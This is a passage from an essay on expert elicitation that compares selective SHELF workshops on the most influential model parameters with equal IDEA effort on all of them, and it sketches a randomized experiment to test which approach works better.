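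Neither result shows whether rationing workshops is safe, because rationing leaves errors mainly in the parameters that matter least. Ng and Abramson acknowledged that Pathfinder's variables were not equally important. For example, the diagnosis of hairy cell leukaemia depends entirely on the presence of hairy cells, so an error in that probability matters a great deal, while a diagnosis based on many symptoms can still be correct despite an error in the probability for one of them.

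The table's columns also allow a rough comparison of careful and crude treatment of one group of parameters. Using the expert's disease frequencies improved accuracy by ten percentage points when the symptom probabilities were carefully estimated, but did not help once errors in those probabilities reached 0.025. Careful work on some parameters can be wasted if more influential ones are rough, which supports starting with the most influential.

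### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Neither Hanea and colleagues nor Soares and colleagues mention a study that compares selective workshops with equal effort on every parameter. Hanea and colleagues list many open research questions, including how many questions experts can answer in a day, but not how to divide experts' time among a model's parameters. The case for selective workshops therefore rests on calculations like those for the importer and on studies of the approach's separate parts.

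A direct test would need models whose inputs and results the researchers could look up but the experts did not know, such as last year's spoilage costs at several importers. Suppose each model had 30 parameters and each panel had two days, enough for about five parameters with SHELF or all 30 with IDEA. Researchers could assign models at random to four treatments:

- **Selective effort.** Analysts make minimal assessments of all 30 parameters, rank them and hold SHELF workshops for the top five.
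- **Equal effort.** A panel judges all 30 parameters using IDEA.
- **Random selection.** SHELF workshops cover five parameters drawn by lot, and the rest keep their minimal assessments.
- **No experts.** All 30 parameters keep their minimal assessments.

Comparing workshops on the top-ranked parameters with workshops on randomly chosen ones would show whether the ranking adds anything. The researchers should score the distribution of each model's result as well as the parameters. If the models informed decisions, the researchers should also record how much money the decisions made under each treatment would have cost.

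The main obstacle is the number of models needed, because each model yields only one result to check. The researchers would need about 62 models per method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time from one whose ranges contain it only 70% of the time. With six experts spending two days on each model, each treatment that uses a panel would take 744 expert-days. Logarithmic scores would make better use of each result and might reduce the number of models needed.

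An organisation could run a much cheaper partial test on a small model. Its analysts would write down a minimal assessment of every parameter, and experts would then judge all the parameters in full workshops. The analysts would run the model with the workshop judgements, then rerun it with the minimal assessments put back for the low-ranked parameters, and see how much the result changed. A large change would be a reason to stop trusting the ranking, although the test would not show which version was closer to the truth.
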